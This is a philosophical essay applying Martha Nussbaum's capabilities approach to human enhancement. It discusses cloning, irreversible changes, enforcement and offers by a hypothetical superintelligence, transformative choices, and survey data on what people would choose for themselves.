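Nussbaum doesn't want an appeal to nature to fill the gap either, and in the 2008 essay she calls the rhetoric of nature "singularly unhelpful". Sport depends on unnatural things such as tennis rackets, vaulting poles and running shoes, and she cares whether a particular aid is dangerous or unfair. She also can't understand why people think human cloning violates dignity. Identical twins have dignity, and a clone would differ from the original more than twins differ from each other, because the two would belong to different generations. Her worries about cloning are practical. Immature methods might produce people who could not live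 full lives, or the rich might raise clones for their organs, as in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*.

Goldin thinks she has missed the bioconservative objection that developing cloning threatens human life as such, whatever the dignity of the individual clone. But his own test gives this objection little support, because a healthy clone could have all ten capabilities, and so could everyone else.

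Human nature might still matter in another way. Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, agree that the traits most people happen to have are a mixture of good and bad. They distinguish these from "human form", which, like Nussbaum's species norm, is tied to what is good for human beings. Their example is the birds of Chernobyl, which have unusually small brains. These birds are stunted, and would still be stunted if radiation covered the earth and every bird were like them. On this view, eliminating part of the human form counts against an enhancement, though other reasons can outweigh this, and improving part of it counts in favour. Groll and Lott think their position gives modest support to enhancement, if it supports either side.

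Goldin is least sure about indefinite life extension, which he discusses in a note. Kass argues that an immortal life would not be a human one. Nussbaum, who welcomes longer lives, draws the line where a life becomes "nothing like a human life at all", as in a persistent vegetative state. Goldin sides with Kass and suggests that ageing and facing death gracefully might be exercises of basic capabilities. Neither is on Nussbaum's list. Even if they were, a treatment would remove them only if people couldn't stop taking it. A woman of 140 who can stop her treatment can still grow old, just as a person who fasts can still eat.

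Making death impossible would be different from extending life to 150 years, and Nussbaum's early essays do treat immortal beings as outside human life. But even if an endless life wouldn't be human, it might still be worth having. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Blackford quotes, asks why people shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human".

### Giving up a capability for good

A widow who wants to stop grieving can throw herself into work, or take a sedative to get through the funeral. In Nussbaum's terms she is declining a functioning, and nobody may force her to grieve. But if she asks for an operation that would permanently remove her ability to grieve, the principle that people may decline a functioning doesn't cover it, because the operation would also take the choice to grieve away from her future self.

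It doesn't follow that a government may stop her. Nussbaum holds that a mentally fit adult may choose suicide, which ends all ten capabilities, so she can hardly object in principle to an adult giving up one. Her rule that governments may not offer public humiliation leaves people free to choose a humiliating friendship or marriage. At most, this rule suggests a government could refuse to supply the operation while leaving it legal.

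Still, unlike someone who dies by suicide, the widow goes on living, but below the threshold for emotions. She would have a claim to help getting back above it, so society has a reason to prefer reversible methods and to make her wait. Nussbaum supports suicide hotlines and counselling because many suicidal people are temporarily depressed and are later glad to be alive. A newly bereaved woman may change her mind too.

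An enhancement can remove people's motive to reverse it. A daily pill that removed every unpleasant feeling would be easy to stop taking, but its users might never feel the discontent that would lead them to stop. A treatment that lapsed every few years, so that people had to choose it again in their ordinary state of mind, would protect the capability better than a right to quit.

The case for a ban is much stronger when the person losing the capability has not chosen the loss. Nussbaum justifies compulsory schooling by appealing to the child's future capabilities, and the same reason implies that parents should not be able to have a child engineered to feel no grief. There is also a good case for banning changes that destroy practical reason, since a person who has lost it can't reconsider anything. Nussbaum respects people who join authoritarian religious communities or the military, but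 a monk, unlike a member of the Borg, can still think about leaving. Goldin's test is therefore most convincing for the hive mind and for changes to children, and much less convincing for adults who want to alter one part of their lives.

### Enforcement by a superintelligence

Governments enforce bans on medical technologies imperfectly, since patients can travel to countries with different laws. Voters can also repeal a ban they come to regret. A superintelligence that monitored every laboratory and clinic could enforce a single limit everywhere. This would help prevent changes that a few reckless people could impose on everyone, such as an engineered trait that spread through the population.

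Perfect enforcement would also make mistakes much harder to correct. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, despite the kind of repugnance that Kass felt, and people came to accept the procedure largely because they met the families it created. If a perfect enforcer had acted on that repugnance in the 1970s, those families would not have existed, and there would be far less evidence that the repugnance was misplaced.

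Nussbaum's list counts against a limit on enhancement that the people living under it can't revise. The tenth item includes being able to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life, and what people may do to their own bodies and minds is surely such a choice. An enforcer that ignored every vote on enhancement would put the whole population below the threshold for that capability in order to protect the other capabilities. Goldin calls the choice of technologies "ultimately a political matter" and relies on public deliberation to restrain transhumanists, though he admits he can't say what would keep the agreed list from changing.

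A ban on merging everyone into a hive mind might deserve more protection than an ordinary law, because if a majority voted for the merger, nobody would be left to vote to reverse it. The ban would have to be narrow. An enforcer that strictly applied Goldin's phrase about "significant strides" could take away the implants that let patients with aphasia speak.

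## Offering capabilities beyond the human range

Nussbaum's list gives society a reason to forbid an enhancement only if it destroys a central capability, so a society with a superintelligence could still offer people many enhancements. An enhancement could raise the level of a capability on the list, as a longer life or a stronger memory would. It could also add a capability that no human has ever had, such as a new sense, or replace a listed capability with something else.

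### Raising, adding and replacing

Raising a capability already on the list causes the least trouble. Someone who lives to 150 has more of the first capability, and someone who remembers every page they read has more of the fourth. *The Case for Enhancing People*, in The New Atlantis, quotes the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton's 2008 argument that enhanced intelligence or athleticism threatens none of the central capabilities. She is right about most cases, but more of one capability can mean less of another. A woman who remembered every insult as clearly as on the day she heard it might find it hard to stay friends with anyone. An offer to improve one capability therefore needs checking against the other nine. If it passes, society may offer the enhancement, but owes it to everyone only if the threshold has risen.

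A new capability may not add an item to Nussbaum's list. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), a paper on using AI to extend people's intellectual powers, includes in its definition of enhancement any intervention that gives people capabilities that normal humans lack. A magnetic sense like that of many birds would be a new capability by this definition, but whether it would be a new item on the list depends on the wording. The early version summarised in *We Can Flourish as More than Human* (Blackford, 2004) mentions "the five senses", but the later version mentions only "the senses", which could include a sixth. A clearer case of a new item would be the power to rewrite one's own desires directly, so that a smoker could remove the craving and a bored husband could make himself fall in love again. People can now do this only slowly and unreliably, and none of the ten items describes it, though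 practical reason comes close.

A new ability would start outside the list, and being new wouldn't by itself make it worth having. Ratti and Graves point out that becoming able to work as a hitman expands what a person can do without helping them flourish. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) measures flourishing differently, using "an extensible structure rather than a closed list" that covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. On that approach, a magnetic sense has value if it makes someone's life go better, though such gains can't automatically make up for pushing other people below a fundamental threshold. This is compatible with Nussbaum's approach, which concerns what everyone can claim rather than how much good an intervention does. A government deciding what to offer needs to know how much good an ability would do even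 when nobody has a claim to it.

An offer can conflict with the list when it replaces an item. Suppose a computer could run a detailed copy of a woman's brain, so that she went on thinking without a body. She would never be hungry, ill or homeless, but she would also lack bodily health, because that item calls for adequate food and shelter. She could reply that food and shelter matter only to someone who needs them. That reply works when people replace a means but keep the capability, as wheelchair users do when they move about without walking. It works less well if she can no longer touch anyone, because the list also protects sexual satisfaction and human company. If a simulated body gave her those back, she would have replaced her body but kept the capabilities it had supported.

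Some people have wanted to replace human capabilities. Malanowski and Baima (2022), in *Human Nature and Aspiring the Divine*, describe how Plotinus, a third-century follower of Plato, ranked two sets of virtues. "Civic" virtues such as self-control keep appetite and emotion within bounds. The higher "purificatory" virtues remove them, so that courage becomes a lack of fear at the soul's departure from the body. In his view, people who reach this stage give up ordinary goodness and live like gods. By Nussbaum's standard, they have lost most of the capability for emotion, and no amount of wisdom could make up for the loss.

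### The case for offering

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the best-known defender of radical enhancement. His *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* (2013) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity far beyond what any present human can reach. The capacities he considers are healthspan (the time a person stays fully healthy and active), cognition and emotion. He argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for us. These claims are cautious, since a single good way of being posthuman would make them true.

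In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom argues that human biology gives us access to only a small part of a much larger space of possible lives, thoughts and relationships. That part is very unlikely to contain everything worth having. He asks what Beethoven or Goethe might have become with another few decades of health, while admitting that they might have turned into grumpy old men who talked only about their early successes. The argument is a good reason to explore, but it doesn't show that any particular change would be good, since a larger space presumably contains more miserable lives as well as more wonderful ones. People who can decline an offer, or try it and stop, are better able to find the good ones than people whose government has chosen for them.

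Critics such as Kass fear that posthumans would undermine human dignity. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies that dignity can mean either full moral status, which all human beings have, or a kind of excellence that people have to different degrees. Societies have extended moral status to more and more people without taking it from those who already had it, and they could do the same for posthumans. Bostrom thinks dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on where it came from. Nussbaum's test requires human parents, so it would exclude a person whom a superintelligence designed from scratch, however much that person could do. A society that offered such radical changes would have good reason to prefer Bostrom's test on this point.

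Blackford argues for enhancement from within Nussbaum's framework. He thinks we would remain between the beasts and the gods however far we enhanced ourselves, because we would still be part of nature and have limits. Enhanced people could therefore flourish, but only by using their new powers. Someone with a much better mind would need projects hard enough to challenge it. In Nussbaum's terms, an offer that enlarged people's abilities without giving them opportunities to use those abilities would improve their internal capabilities but not their combined capabilities.

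Blackford also worries that a rich and self-perpetuating class might keep enhancements for itself. He would prevent this by encouraging enhancements that can become common and are useful in many plans of life. Buchanan and his colleagues used a similar idea, all-purpose abilities, in *From Chance to Choice* to limit what a society owes, while Blackford uses his to decide what a society should promote.

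Neither Bostrom nor Blackford gives a detailed way to tell which enhancements are improvements. In *Ideas of Perfection and the Ethics of Human Enhancement*, Roduit, Heilinger and Baumann suggest using the central capabilities. They believe much of the debate relies on unstated ideas of a perfect human being, and they want to state one openly. Their ideal person has central capabilities that "can be maximized harmoniously". This requirement of harmony would count against the memory that ruins friendships.

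The proposal is more useful to a person deciding what to accept than to a government. Nussbaum keeps her list to a minimum so that people with different ideals can all endorse it, and these people disagree about what an ideal human would be. Several of the items also have no obvious maximum. Living longer in good health is plausibly better, but it is unclear what the greatest possible capacity for grief would be or why anyone would want it. The proposal also gives no credit to goods of a wholly new kind, since a magnetic sense, for example, would count as an improvement only if it served one of the ten capabilities.

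### Odysseus and Calypso

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the nymph Calypso offers Odysseus immortality if he will stay with her, but he chooses a dangerous voyage home to Penelope, his mortal wife. Nussbaum discusses this choice in *Transcending Humanity*, the closing essay of *Love's Knowledge* (1990). She thinks readers want Odysseus to go because the things they admire in him would have no place in Calypso's paradise. Nobody can be brave if nothing can hurt them, and a running race would be pointless for a god who can be anywhere at will.

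Nussbaum leaves room for people to improve, but she distinguishes excelling within human life from leaving it for the life of another kind of being. A runner who breaks a record excels within human life, as does someone who learns to understand other people more deeply. Nussbaum thinks that wanting to leave human life altogether is incoherent, because people would give up the conditions under which the goods they want more of make sense.

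In a chapter on the Roman poet Lucretius in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), Martha Nussbaum argues that human virtues and relationships depend on mortality. Fischer (1999) quotes the main steps of her argument in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*. On her account, courage is a way of acting in the face of death, moderation controls appetites that can make a person ill and eventually kill them, and justice and generosity concern the sharing of things like food that people need to stay alive. If children could survive without parents, and citizens without a city, human relationships would become as optional and playful as those of Homer's gods. She concludes that removing mortality would "bring about the death of value as we know it".

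Fischer doubts that immortality would change our values so much. People who could not die might still face terrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from those they love, and could face them bravely. Parents would still have to protect their children from injury. A failed marriage would still hurt, and the pain might last much longer.

Nussbaum's earlier work gives Fischer some support. She says in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), as quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*, that courage requires the risk "of death or of serious damage". If the risk of serious damage is enough, people who could not die could still be courageous, as long as they could be seriously harmed. Her argument is strongest against a life in which nothing can go badly wrong. It has little force against a life of 150 years, since people would still die and would still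 need food, parents and cities. Most offers to raise an item on the list would likewise leave people mortal and dependent in these ways.

Nussbaum draws on Aristotle for her picture of human limits, but his work fits it poorly in places. Malanowski and Baima quote a passage near the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics* in which he rejects the advice that mortals should think only mortal thoughts, and urges people to "assimilate to the immortals" as far as they can. He is referring to contemplation, which he ranks above practical virtue partly because it is more self-sufficient. It doesn't require someone to rescue, as bravery does. Nussbaum could reply that contemplation is a human activity, so doing more of it is still excelling within human life.

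Malanowski and Baima report a similar objection from the philosopher Susan Levin, who says transhumanists waver between wanting better humans and wanting a different kind of being that merely descends from us. If they want more virtue and reason, which are human qualities, it isn't clear why the result should be posthuman. If they want something else, they can't argue for it by appealing to the value of virtue and reason.

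Even if Nussbaum is right that the wish to leave human life is incoherent, she can't build that argument into a political list that people of every faith are supposed to accept. Many Christians and Muslims hope for an eternal life very different from this one, and a state that called their hope incoherent would be taking sides. *Judaism and Theology in Martha Nussbaum's Ethics* (2003) objects that her account of transcendence leaves no room for theology at all. The argument about Odysseus is therefore more useful for helping people decide what to accept than for settling what a society may offer them.

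### Whether "posthuman" is a reason

Bostrom's claim that becoming posthuman could be good for us requires some way of comparing our lives with posthuman ones. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), Vaccari argues that this comparison fails for posthumanity as a whole. It would require posthumans to be enough like us for their lives to be good by standards we understand, and to share values that most people hold.

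Vaccari's example of a reasonable leap is kite-surfing. Someone who has never tried it can still agree to go for reasons they already understand: it is safe, it will be fun, and they like flying. Bostrom thinks people can see at least the "nearer shores" of posthumanity this way. But a whole posthuman future would result from countless decisions by people with different values, so nobody who agrees to it knows what they are agreeing to. Vaccari concludes that unknowns can't be reasons and that the idea of posthumanity carries no moral force in arguments about enhancement.

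This objection is convincing against a collective project of improving the species. It doesn't count against particular enhancements, and Vaccari says it isn't meant to. Someone who wants a better memory to learn languages has an ordinary reason for wanting it, whether or not the result makes them posthuman. The objection also goes too far if it implies that people should never choose what they can't fully imagine. Couples have a first child without knowing what parenthood will be like for them, but they can rely on what other parents tell them and on knowing that parenthood serves things they already care about.

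Vaccari points out a limit that even transhumanists have to accept. Bostrom wants people to choose their enhancements for reasons, so each enhancement must leave them able to do so. In that respect, transhumanists ironically end up with something like the bioconservative position that one core human capacity must be preserved. That capacity is close to practical reason on Nussbaum's list, so even people who reject the rest of her theory have a reason to make every offer of enhancement conditional on keeping it.

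### When the limits become optional

Nussbaum discusses beings who can't be hurt or can't die. A superintelligence could put people in a less familiar position, in which they still have human limits but could drop them whenever they liked. Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose and human nature is fully malleable. People would lose their jobs, which he regards as the easier problem, and many leisure activities would lose their point too. People wouldn't need to exercise if a pill or tiny robots in the blood kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge directly into their brains.

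*A Solved World*, Arena Magazine's review of the book, describes how much of what we think we enjoy for its own sake is partly useful. Its hardest example is parenting. If an AI nanny were attentive, enriching and flawed in just the right ways, parents who insisted on looking after their children themselves might be giving them worse care.

One of Bostrom's suggestions is that people could take on artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but accepting the rule that it must be hit with a club creates an activity worth doing. *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a collection of responses on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a reviewer who complains that Bostrom's book surveys possible sources of meaning without choosing one.

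Ending compulsory limits would affect some goods more than others, because they depend on limits in different ways. Sport would be affected least. Athletic excellence needs a limit that everyone in the contest accepts, but it doesn't matter whether they could have exceeded it. Climbers had been able to use bottled oxygen on Everest for decades when Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler reached the summit without it in 1978, and people admired them more for refusing it. If anything, Nussbaum's example of the race supports offering enhancements, as long as the people who decline them can still race one another.

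Courage is different, because people can't produce it by agreeing on a rule. A firefighter who switches off a perfect protective suit before entering a burning house is reckless rather than braver than her colleagues, because the added risk helps nobody. Courage needs a danger that people can't remove, or can't remove without giving up something important. A superintelligence that removed most dangers would leave fewer occasions for courage. This would be a real loss, but hardly anyone would allow house fires to continue so that firefighters could be brave. Any courage that remained would concern the harms on Fischer's list that are hardest to prevent, such as losing another person's love.

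Care falls in between. A machine might do the useful work of parenting better, but the rest of a parent's value to a child depends on who the parent is. A girl in a school play wants her own father in the audience, not a more attentive spectator. Parenting could still suffer, because a father whom nobody needs for anything might find it harder to stay close to his children. But nothing in Bostrom's world forces him to hand over the work, and the capability for affiliation requires only that he and his children have a real opportunity to live closely together.

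Mortality became optional for Odysseus when Calypso offered to make him immortal, and he went home anyway. His love for Penelope didn't lose its value because he had an alternative, and readers may even think better of it. To that extent the story supports making the offer. However, Calypso's offer ended when he sailed, and a superintelligence's offer would probably remain open. Odysseus would have to refuse it again every day, and again when he became ill. Penelope would have the same offer. If she grew old beside him when she could have been cured, her death would be her choice and no longer something that happened to both of them, and he might spend her last years asking her to choose otherwise.

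A person could avoid this by giving up the offer for good, but that would bind a future self who might see things differently. A gentler arrangement would let people set the offer aside for a long period, say ten years, without being reminded of it. Neither fully restores the old situation, because both require a decision that mortal people never had to make.

### What a superintelligence could owe people who can't judge the offer

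The hardest offers to assess are the ones whose value people can't grasp without first accepting them. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom compares us with chimpanzees, which can't understand human philosophy or ambition, and a posthuman life might contain goods that we are equally unable to understand. Nussbaum justifies the entitlements on her list by having people reflect on whether a life without a capability falls short of dignity. If Bostrom is right, that method is unavailable here, because nobody can make this judgment about a capability they can't conceive of. These goods might be enormously valuable, but no unenhanced person could have a claim to them as a matter of minimum justice.

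Asking people who have already accepted the new capabilities doesn't solve the problem, because their testimony is poor evidence. Bostrom (2010), in *Letter from Utopia*, imagines a letter to the reader from one of the reader's own possible futures, describing a wonderful life and urging the reader to choose it. The letter is moving, but we don't hear from the reader's other possible futures, each of which might have recommended itself as warmly. Blackford makes a related point about Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose contented citizens would never want to live in our society. Their satisfaction doesn't show that their lives are better, because their rulers have removed love, art and friendship along with the ability to miss them. A superintelligence that could reshape what people want could obtain enthusiastic testimony for almost any change.

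People who had accepted an enhancement, lived with it for some time and then gone back would be better witnesses, because they would have known both lives and would have no reason to defend a choice they had since reversed. Their evidence would still be imperfect, because they might remember the enhanced life only dimly. But a superintelligence that wanted people to judge an offer well would have reason to develop reversible versions first, even if a permanent one were easier to make.

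Bostrom has another answer, which borrows a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis. Something is valuable to a person, on this theory, if they would want to want it once they were fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. So a posthuman life could be valuable to someone who now has no wish for it. Vaccari rejects this along with Bostrom's other theories of value. The trouble in the present case is that a person may need posthuman powers to be fully acquainted with a posthuman life, and by then the one judging may care about different things. A superintelligence might be able to predict the verdict accurately all the same. That would be a good reason to make the offer and to recommend it. It would not be a reason to go ahead without the person's agreement, since their capability for practical reason includes judging such recommendations for themselves. (Parents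 do send young children to school before the children can see the point, but the children are going to become adults anyway. Nobody has to become posthuman.)

By Nussbaum's standard, then, people could claim help in judging an enhancement. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* counts informed choice, freedom from manipulation, a way out and the ability to revise one's goals as parts of value in their own right, and all four apply here. For a magnetic sense, the system could explain that it would let people find their way home in thick fog, and that some people who had it found the constant awareness of north distracting. The system should also admit what it can't convey, such as how the sense feels. It could offer a much larger enhancement in smaller steps, so that people could assess each step with the understanding gained from the last and stop at any point.

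There may be goods that people could not reach by any series of steps they understood. Nussbaum held that people don't owe chimpanzees language lessons, because language is a frill in a chimpanzee's life. Similarly, a superintelligence would not owe human beings abilities that have no use in any life they could recognise as theirs. But a human being, unlike a chimpanzee, can ask what she is missing, and a superintelligence that knew of such goods would owe her a truthful answer, even if it could tell her little more than that they exist.

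## Leaving enhancement to each person's choice

Someone who has heard an honest account of an enhancement still has to decide whether to accept it. Nussbaum's rule is that society should secure capabilities and let each person choose whether to exercise them. This suggests that if a superintelligence developed a safe treatment for ageing, society should make it available to every adult. A woman who turned it down would be like a person who has food but chooses to fast.

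### How far Nussbaum's rule reaches

The rule is about how a government should secure the ten capabilities on the list, and most enhancements go beyond them, so the rule doesn't establish this policy by itself. But Nussbaum's reasons for the rule apply to enhancements too. Her respect for people's different ways of life counts equally against a government enhancing people without asking them and a government banning a safe enhancement because most voters find it distasteful.

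Nussbaum applies this reasoning to risky choices that have little to do with her list. She would decriminalise recreational drugs for adults, because Americans may already climb mountains, sail and box, and she considers boxing far riskier than marijuana. She has a horror of drugs herself, but thinks it would be disrespectful to impose her preference on anyone else. She thinks the government should warn adults forcefully and keep drugs away from children. She takes a similar view of sex work, and adds that poor women need education and other jobs to choose from. By the same reasoning, people who dislike brain implants should not be allowed to stop their neighbours from getting them, and the government should make sure that nobody has to accept an implant to earn a living.

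Nussbaum was less permissive in earlier work. *Capabilities for All?* (Begon 2017) collects passages from *Women and Human Development* (2000) in which she says that some capabilities are so important that a government may sometimes promote the functioning itself, even for adults. She also thought the state could often interfere when an adult wanted to permanently give up a major capability. Begon lists drug use and suicide among the practices Nussbaum would have prohibited on this basis. By 2008 Nussbaum defended both as choices for adults, with safeguards.

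Begon argues that even the later theory leaves people too little freedom. Each item on the list is an opportunity to do something Nussbaum considers valuable, which doesn't help people who don't value it or can't do it. Begon would replace these opportunities with control over central areas of life, including the freedom to live in ways that most people think worthless. On this version, a woman who wants to see ultraviolet light and a man who wants to keep ordinary eyes both have a claim to decide for themselves, without having to show that their choice is valuable. But it is less clear what society would have to provide. Control over one's eyesight could mean that nobody interferes, or that the state pays for any new eyes a person asks for. Nussbaum's thresholds at least limit what people can claim, and Begon's version would need its own limits.

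Tengland (2019), in *Health and capabilities*, objects from the opposite direction. Like Arneson, he thinks people need an acceptable degree of actual health, because their other capabilities depend on the abilities to think, feel and make plans, which illness can take away. He borrows a distinction between being able to do something and being able to learn to do it. Under a good school system, for example, adults can read, rather than merely having the chance to learn.

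Under this distinction, offering everyone a treatment for better memory would make everyone able to acquire a better memory, but only those who accepted the treatment would have one. The offer is enough as long as people with ordinary memories can live with dignity. If life without the treatment became as hard as life now is without being able to read, an offer would no longer be enough, and the treatment would start to resemble schooling.

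### What people say they would choose

The case for leaving enhancement to each person is stronger if people want different things. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked people what they would choose for themselves if nothing stood in the way. Their first study surveyed 2,392 members of an online panel in nine countries and territories on five continents. Their second covered 27 countries and territories and included 5,650 people, after the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check or lived elsewhere.

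Participants named their ideal IQ, using a chart that marked 100 as average and 160 as "exceptionally gifted". They also said how long they would like to live, first assuming they aged normally and then assuming they had "a magic pill of eternal youth". They could write "forever" as an answer. They chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100.

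In the first study, the average ideal IQ was about 123, higher than roughly 93 percent of people score. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with the pill, which is slightly less than the longest verified life. More than a third chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose happiness without any sadness. Most people's ideals were therefore moderate enhancements. But with the pill, 29.3 percent wanted to live forever, the most radical option available, so any single level that a government chose for everyone would be wrong for a large share of people.

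Answers also varied between cultures. Hornsey and colleagues predicted that people would have more modest ideals in what they call holistic cultures, which are shaped by traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Hinduism. In both studies, the median ideal lifespan with the pill was 100 in those cultures and 150 elsewhere. The difference in ideal IQ was very small in the second study. A later paper, *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, likewise concludes that the wish to maximise happiness is not universal, and may be a priority mainly in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

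The figures for single countries are much less reliable. Peru's median lifespan with the pill was 150 in the first study and 500 in the second, while China's fell from about 200 to 120. When almost half of a sample answers "forever", a few more people giving that answer can raise the median by centuries.

These answers show that people's wishes differ, but they don't reveal a natural limit to what people want. The chart may have discouraged participants from naming an IQ above 160. IQ is also a relative measure, so if everyone reached the level that now scores 123, the test's publishers would eventually reset that level to 100. Most importantly, participants answered once, about a distant future, and a man of 40 who says he wants to live to 120 might well ask for another ten years when he is 119.

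Some AI developers expect people to divide in a similar way. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which aims to build superintelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he suggests that brain-computer interfaces able to carry large amounts of information could arrive in the 2030s. He predicts that many people will choose to live much as they do now, "but at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'". He doesn't estimate how many. The survey is better evidence that people would divide, although it didn't ask about implants.

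If some people accepted enhancement and others declined, a government would need to know whether those who declined had a real choice. Nussbaum faces the same problem with voting. A citizen who doesn't vote may not care to, or something may be stopping her, and Nussbaum suspects an obstacle when not voting correlates with class, gender or race. If most people who declined a free treatment were poor, the government should check whether they could get time off work for it, or whether doctors had given them reason to distrust medicine.

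### Schooling, humiliation and steroids

Nussbaum makes some exceptions to her preference for choice, and enhancement could resemble any of them. One exception is compulsory schooling, but it applies only to children, so it doesn't justify compulsory enhancement for adults. Nussbaum wouldn't force an adult to take lessons, however much they might gain from them, and the same reasoning would apply to a memory treatment.

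Nussbaum makes a different kind of exception for public humiliation. She imagines a government that gives each citizen a dime and promises to treat them with respect if they pay it back. Anyone who spends it on something else will be publicly humiliated. She thinks a government must not offer this choice, easy as it is, because the purpose of her whole theory is that the state should respect all citizens equally.

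Most offers of enhancement are different, because a person who refuses keeps the same standing. But suppose a government let only people with enhanced memories vote or serve on juries, and then gave the treatment to anyone who asked. Like the offer of a dime, this would let citizens give up their equality. Nussbaum's argument would be an objection to the restriction on voting and jury service, but not to the treatment.

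Nussbaum's argument about steroids also applies to other enhancements. Anabolic steroids damage health, and once many athletes take them, an athlete who doesn't can hardly win. She thinks this puts undue pressure on athletes who don't want to take them and in effect removes their capability to choose. She compares a ban on steroids to a rule that boxers must wear gloves. The ban also has to cover athletes who badly want steroids, since they would otherwise have an unfair advantage. Such a ban limits one person's choice to protect other people's, so someone who wants to leave enhancement to individuals can accept the argument without giving up that principle.

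The argument for a ban applies only when an enhancement is harmful and people are under pressure to use it to keep up. Nussbaum thinks some forms of doping, such as injecting extra red blood cells, are not dangerous in themselves and are wrong only because some competitors break a rule that others keep. She adds that such rules are fairly arbitrary, because athletes may sleep in low-oxygen tents, which have a similar effect. Contest organisers could allow or forbid a safe enhancement that gave an advantage, as long as the same rule applied to everyone. A drug that made music sound richer but took a year off the user's life would be harmful, but nobody would need it to keep up with others, so by Nussbaum's reasoning adults could take it.

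The steroid argument applies fully when an enhancement is harmful and people need it to compete. If a stimulant let lawyers work 20 hours a day but damaged their hearts, and a few lawyers took it and won most of the clients, the rest would have to risk their health or lose their livelihoods. A professional body could ban the drug, as sports federations ban steroids. But lawyers can't leave working life as easily as athletes can leave a sport, and most jobs have no body that sets rules for everyone who competes for them.

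### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

Even a person under no pressure may not know what she is choosing. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) asks you to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. One painless bite would give you immortality, great strength and new senses, but you would have to drink blood from cows or chickens and avoid the sun. All your friends have done it and love their new lives, but they say that nobody can understand those lives without becoming a vampire, and you will never get another chance.

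Paul argues that you can't make this choice in the usual way, by imagining each future and picking the better one. Your friends' enthusiasm helps only a little, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if people can find out what it is like only by having it, such as tasting durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what people care about. Some real decisions involve both, such as having a first child. A man who has been deaf from birth and has built his life around the Deaf community faces a similar decision about a cochlear implant, because he can't know what hearing will be like for him or how it will change his life.

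*On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* (Lyreskog and McKeown, 2022) applies this to enhancement. It argues that a choice is rational only if the person has enough relevant information about the outcome. In its example, a game show contestant picks one of two closed boxes to win as much money as possible. The contestant can see that one box is orange and fluffy and the other is purple and shiny, but has no reason to pick either until the host explains that the purple box always holds more. With a transformative experience, nobody can supply the missing information in advance. Some enhancements, especially changes to people's thinking or moral character, would be transformative, so in some cases a rational and informed choice may be impossible.

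Lyreskog and McKeown recognise that not every new experience raises this problem. Nobody knows what swimming feels like before trying it, but people can watch swimmers, ask them questions and see that the risk is low. A removable magnetic sense would be more like swimming or durian than like becoming a vampire. Extra decades of healthy life would mostly give people more of something they already know. The argument is strongest for changes to a person's emotions or reasoning, where the person who has to live with the result may no longer care about what led to the choice.

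Even there, the argument doesn't favour refusal, because the deaf man can't compare the two lives and so has no better grounds for rejecting the implant than for accepting it. The reason to wait is that a refusal can usually be reversed, while acceptance may be permanent. This doesn't apply to the vampires' offer, which expires, but a superintelligence would have no need to set a deadline.

Refusing doesn't always keep a person in a familiar life either. Tubig and Klein (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, ask whether improving people's thinking through direct brain stimulation would be transformative in Paul's sense. Their question was prompted by a study of people at risk of dementia and people whose partners have it. Someone who expects to develop dementia can't stay as she is by refusing the treatment. She faces two futures that she can't imagine well, and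 at least one of them will change what she cares about.

People can still get information that matters to them as they are now. The deaf man can't learn in advance what hearing is like, but he can find out how many people with implants still sign and how many have kept their Deaf friends. Paul accepts that such general facts help, but thinks it would be unsatisfying to decide so personal a matter on them alone. She thinks the best response is to ask whether you want to discover who you would become. That question has no correct answer, and people can reasonably say yes out of curiosity or no because they are content with their lives.

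Nussbaum would let adults choose an unhealthy life even if they had no good argument for it, so her position doesn't depend on people being able to justify their choices. If some choices about enhancement can never be fully informed, that is a reason to describe them honestly, but it doesn't give anyone else the right to make them.

### An adviser who can predict the answer

A superintelligence might know much more than Paul's vampires about how a change would turn out for a particular person. It might also know how the person would respond to any offer, which raises a separate problem.

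In *Harmful Options* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that offering people an extra option can harm them. A perfectly rational person would never be worse off for having one, because she could ignore it, but he points out that people are not like this. He imagines a computer game with a corridor, always in view, that leads past every enemy to the goal, and argues that even players who never took the corridor would enjoy the game less. The post also relies on findings that people are less happy when they have more options and that resisting a cookie impairs later performance. Psychologists have since struggled to reproduce results of both kinds, but the game example doesn't depend on them, and trying to work beside a phone is a familiar case of the same problem.

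Yudkowsky then asks whether it is kind to offer someone a choice when the adviser can see that they will choose wrongly. A doctor can only guess at what a patient will decide, but a superintelligence might know. Suppose it can predict that a recently divorced man will accept a treatment that weakens his emotional attachments if it mentions the treatment this week, but will refuse if it waits until spring. The man decides in both cases, but the superintelligence settles the outcome by picking the date. Staying silent would also settle the outcome, since he would then go without the treatment.

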